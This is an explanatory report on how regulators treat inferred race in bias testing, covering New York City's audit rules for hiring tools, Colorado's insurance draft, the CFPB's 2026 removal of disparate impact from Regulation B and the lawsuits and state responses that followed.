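Regulators disagree about whether inferred race is good enough for testing decisions about real people. The law firm Ogletree reports that New York City's guidance forbids the use of "imputed or inferred data" in bias audits of hiring software. The city's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool for employment decisions unless they ensure that the tool has been audited for bias and give the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

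According to LexBlog, if an employer has too little demographic information about its own candidates, the auditor may use test data or other employers' historical data. The rule, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, defines test data as data that are not historical. An auditor could presumably write fictitious applications that state each applicant's race, so it would not need to be inferred from names.

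Colorado proposed the opposite approach for life insurance in a draft regulation that would have required insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG and then test whether their underwriting was unfairly discriminatory, starting with decisions to approve or reject applications (summarised in Locke Lord, 2023). The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* says the state had still not adopted testing rules when insurers asked what to include in their reports due in December 2024. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that a later version excuses life, car and health insurers from describing such tests until the state adopts the rules. The draft shows that a regulator was willing to require inferred race, but not that insurers have to use it.

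Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to recognise disparate impact. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a policy that disproportionately harmed a group without a legitimate business justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. An important reason the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) was to look for such effects in car loans.

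According to the National Consumer Law Center, an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule removing it from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that another federal bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has also removed references to disparate impact from its guidance.

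The rule also covers lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and statements that discourage people from applying for credit. By changing which disparities can make a lender liable, it has given federal examiners much less reason to use BISG, though it doesn't affect how accurately BISG estimates race.

Courts may still overturn the rule. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development organisations in Massachusetts sued to block the changes. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such case.

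Some states are moving in the other direction. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in lending and other areas. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Lenders in such states may still want to estimate borrowers' race to check for disparities.

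These laws protect people who apply for jobs, credit or insurance, so none of them sets rules for auditing fictional characters. They would matter if a company used the same model to make decisions about applicants. An employer in New York City could not satisfy Local Law 144 with an audit that inferred candidates' race from their names. Demographic skew in the model's stories also would not show that its hiring decisions were discriminatory, since writing a story and ranking applicants are different tasks.
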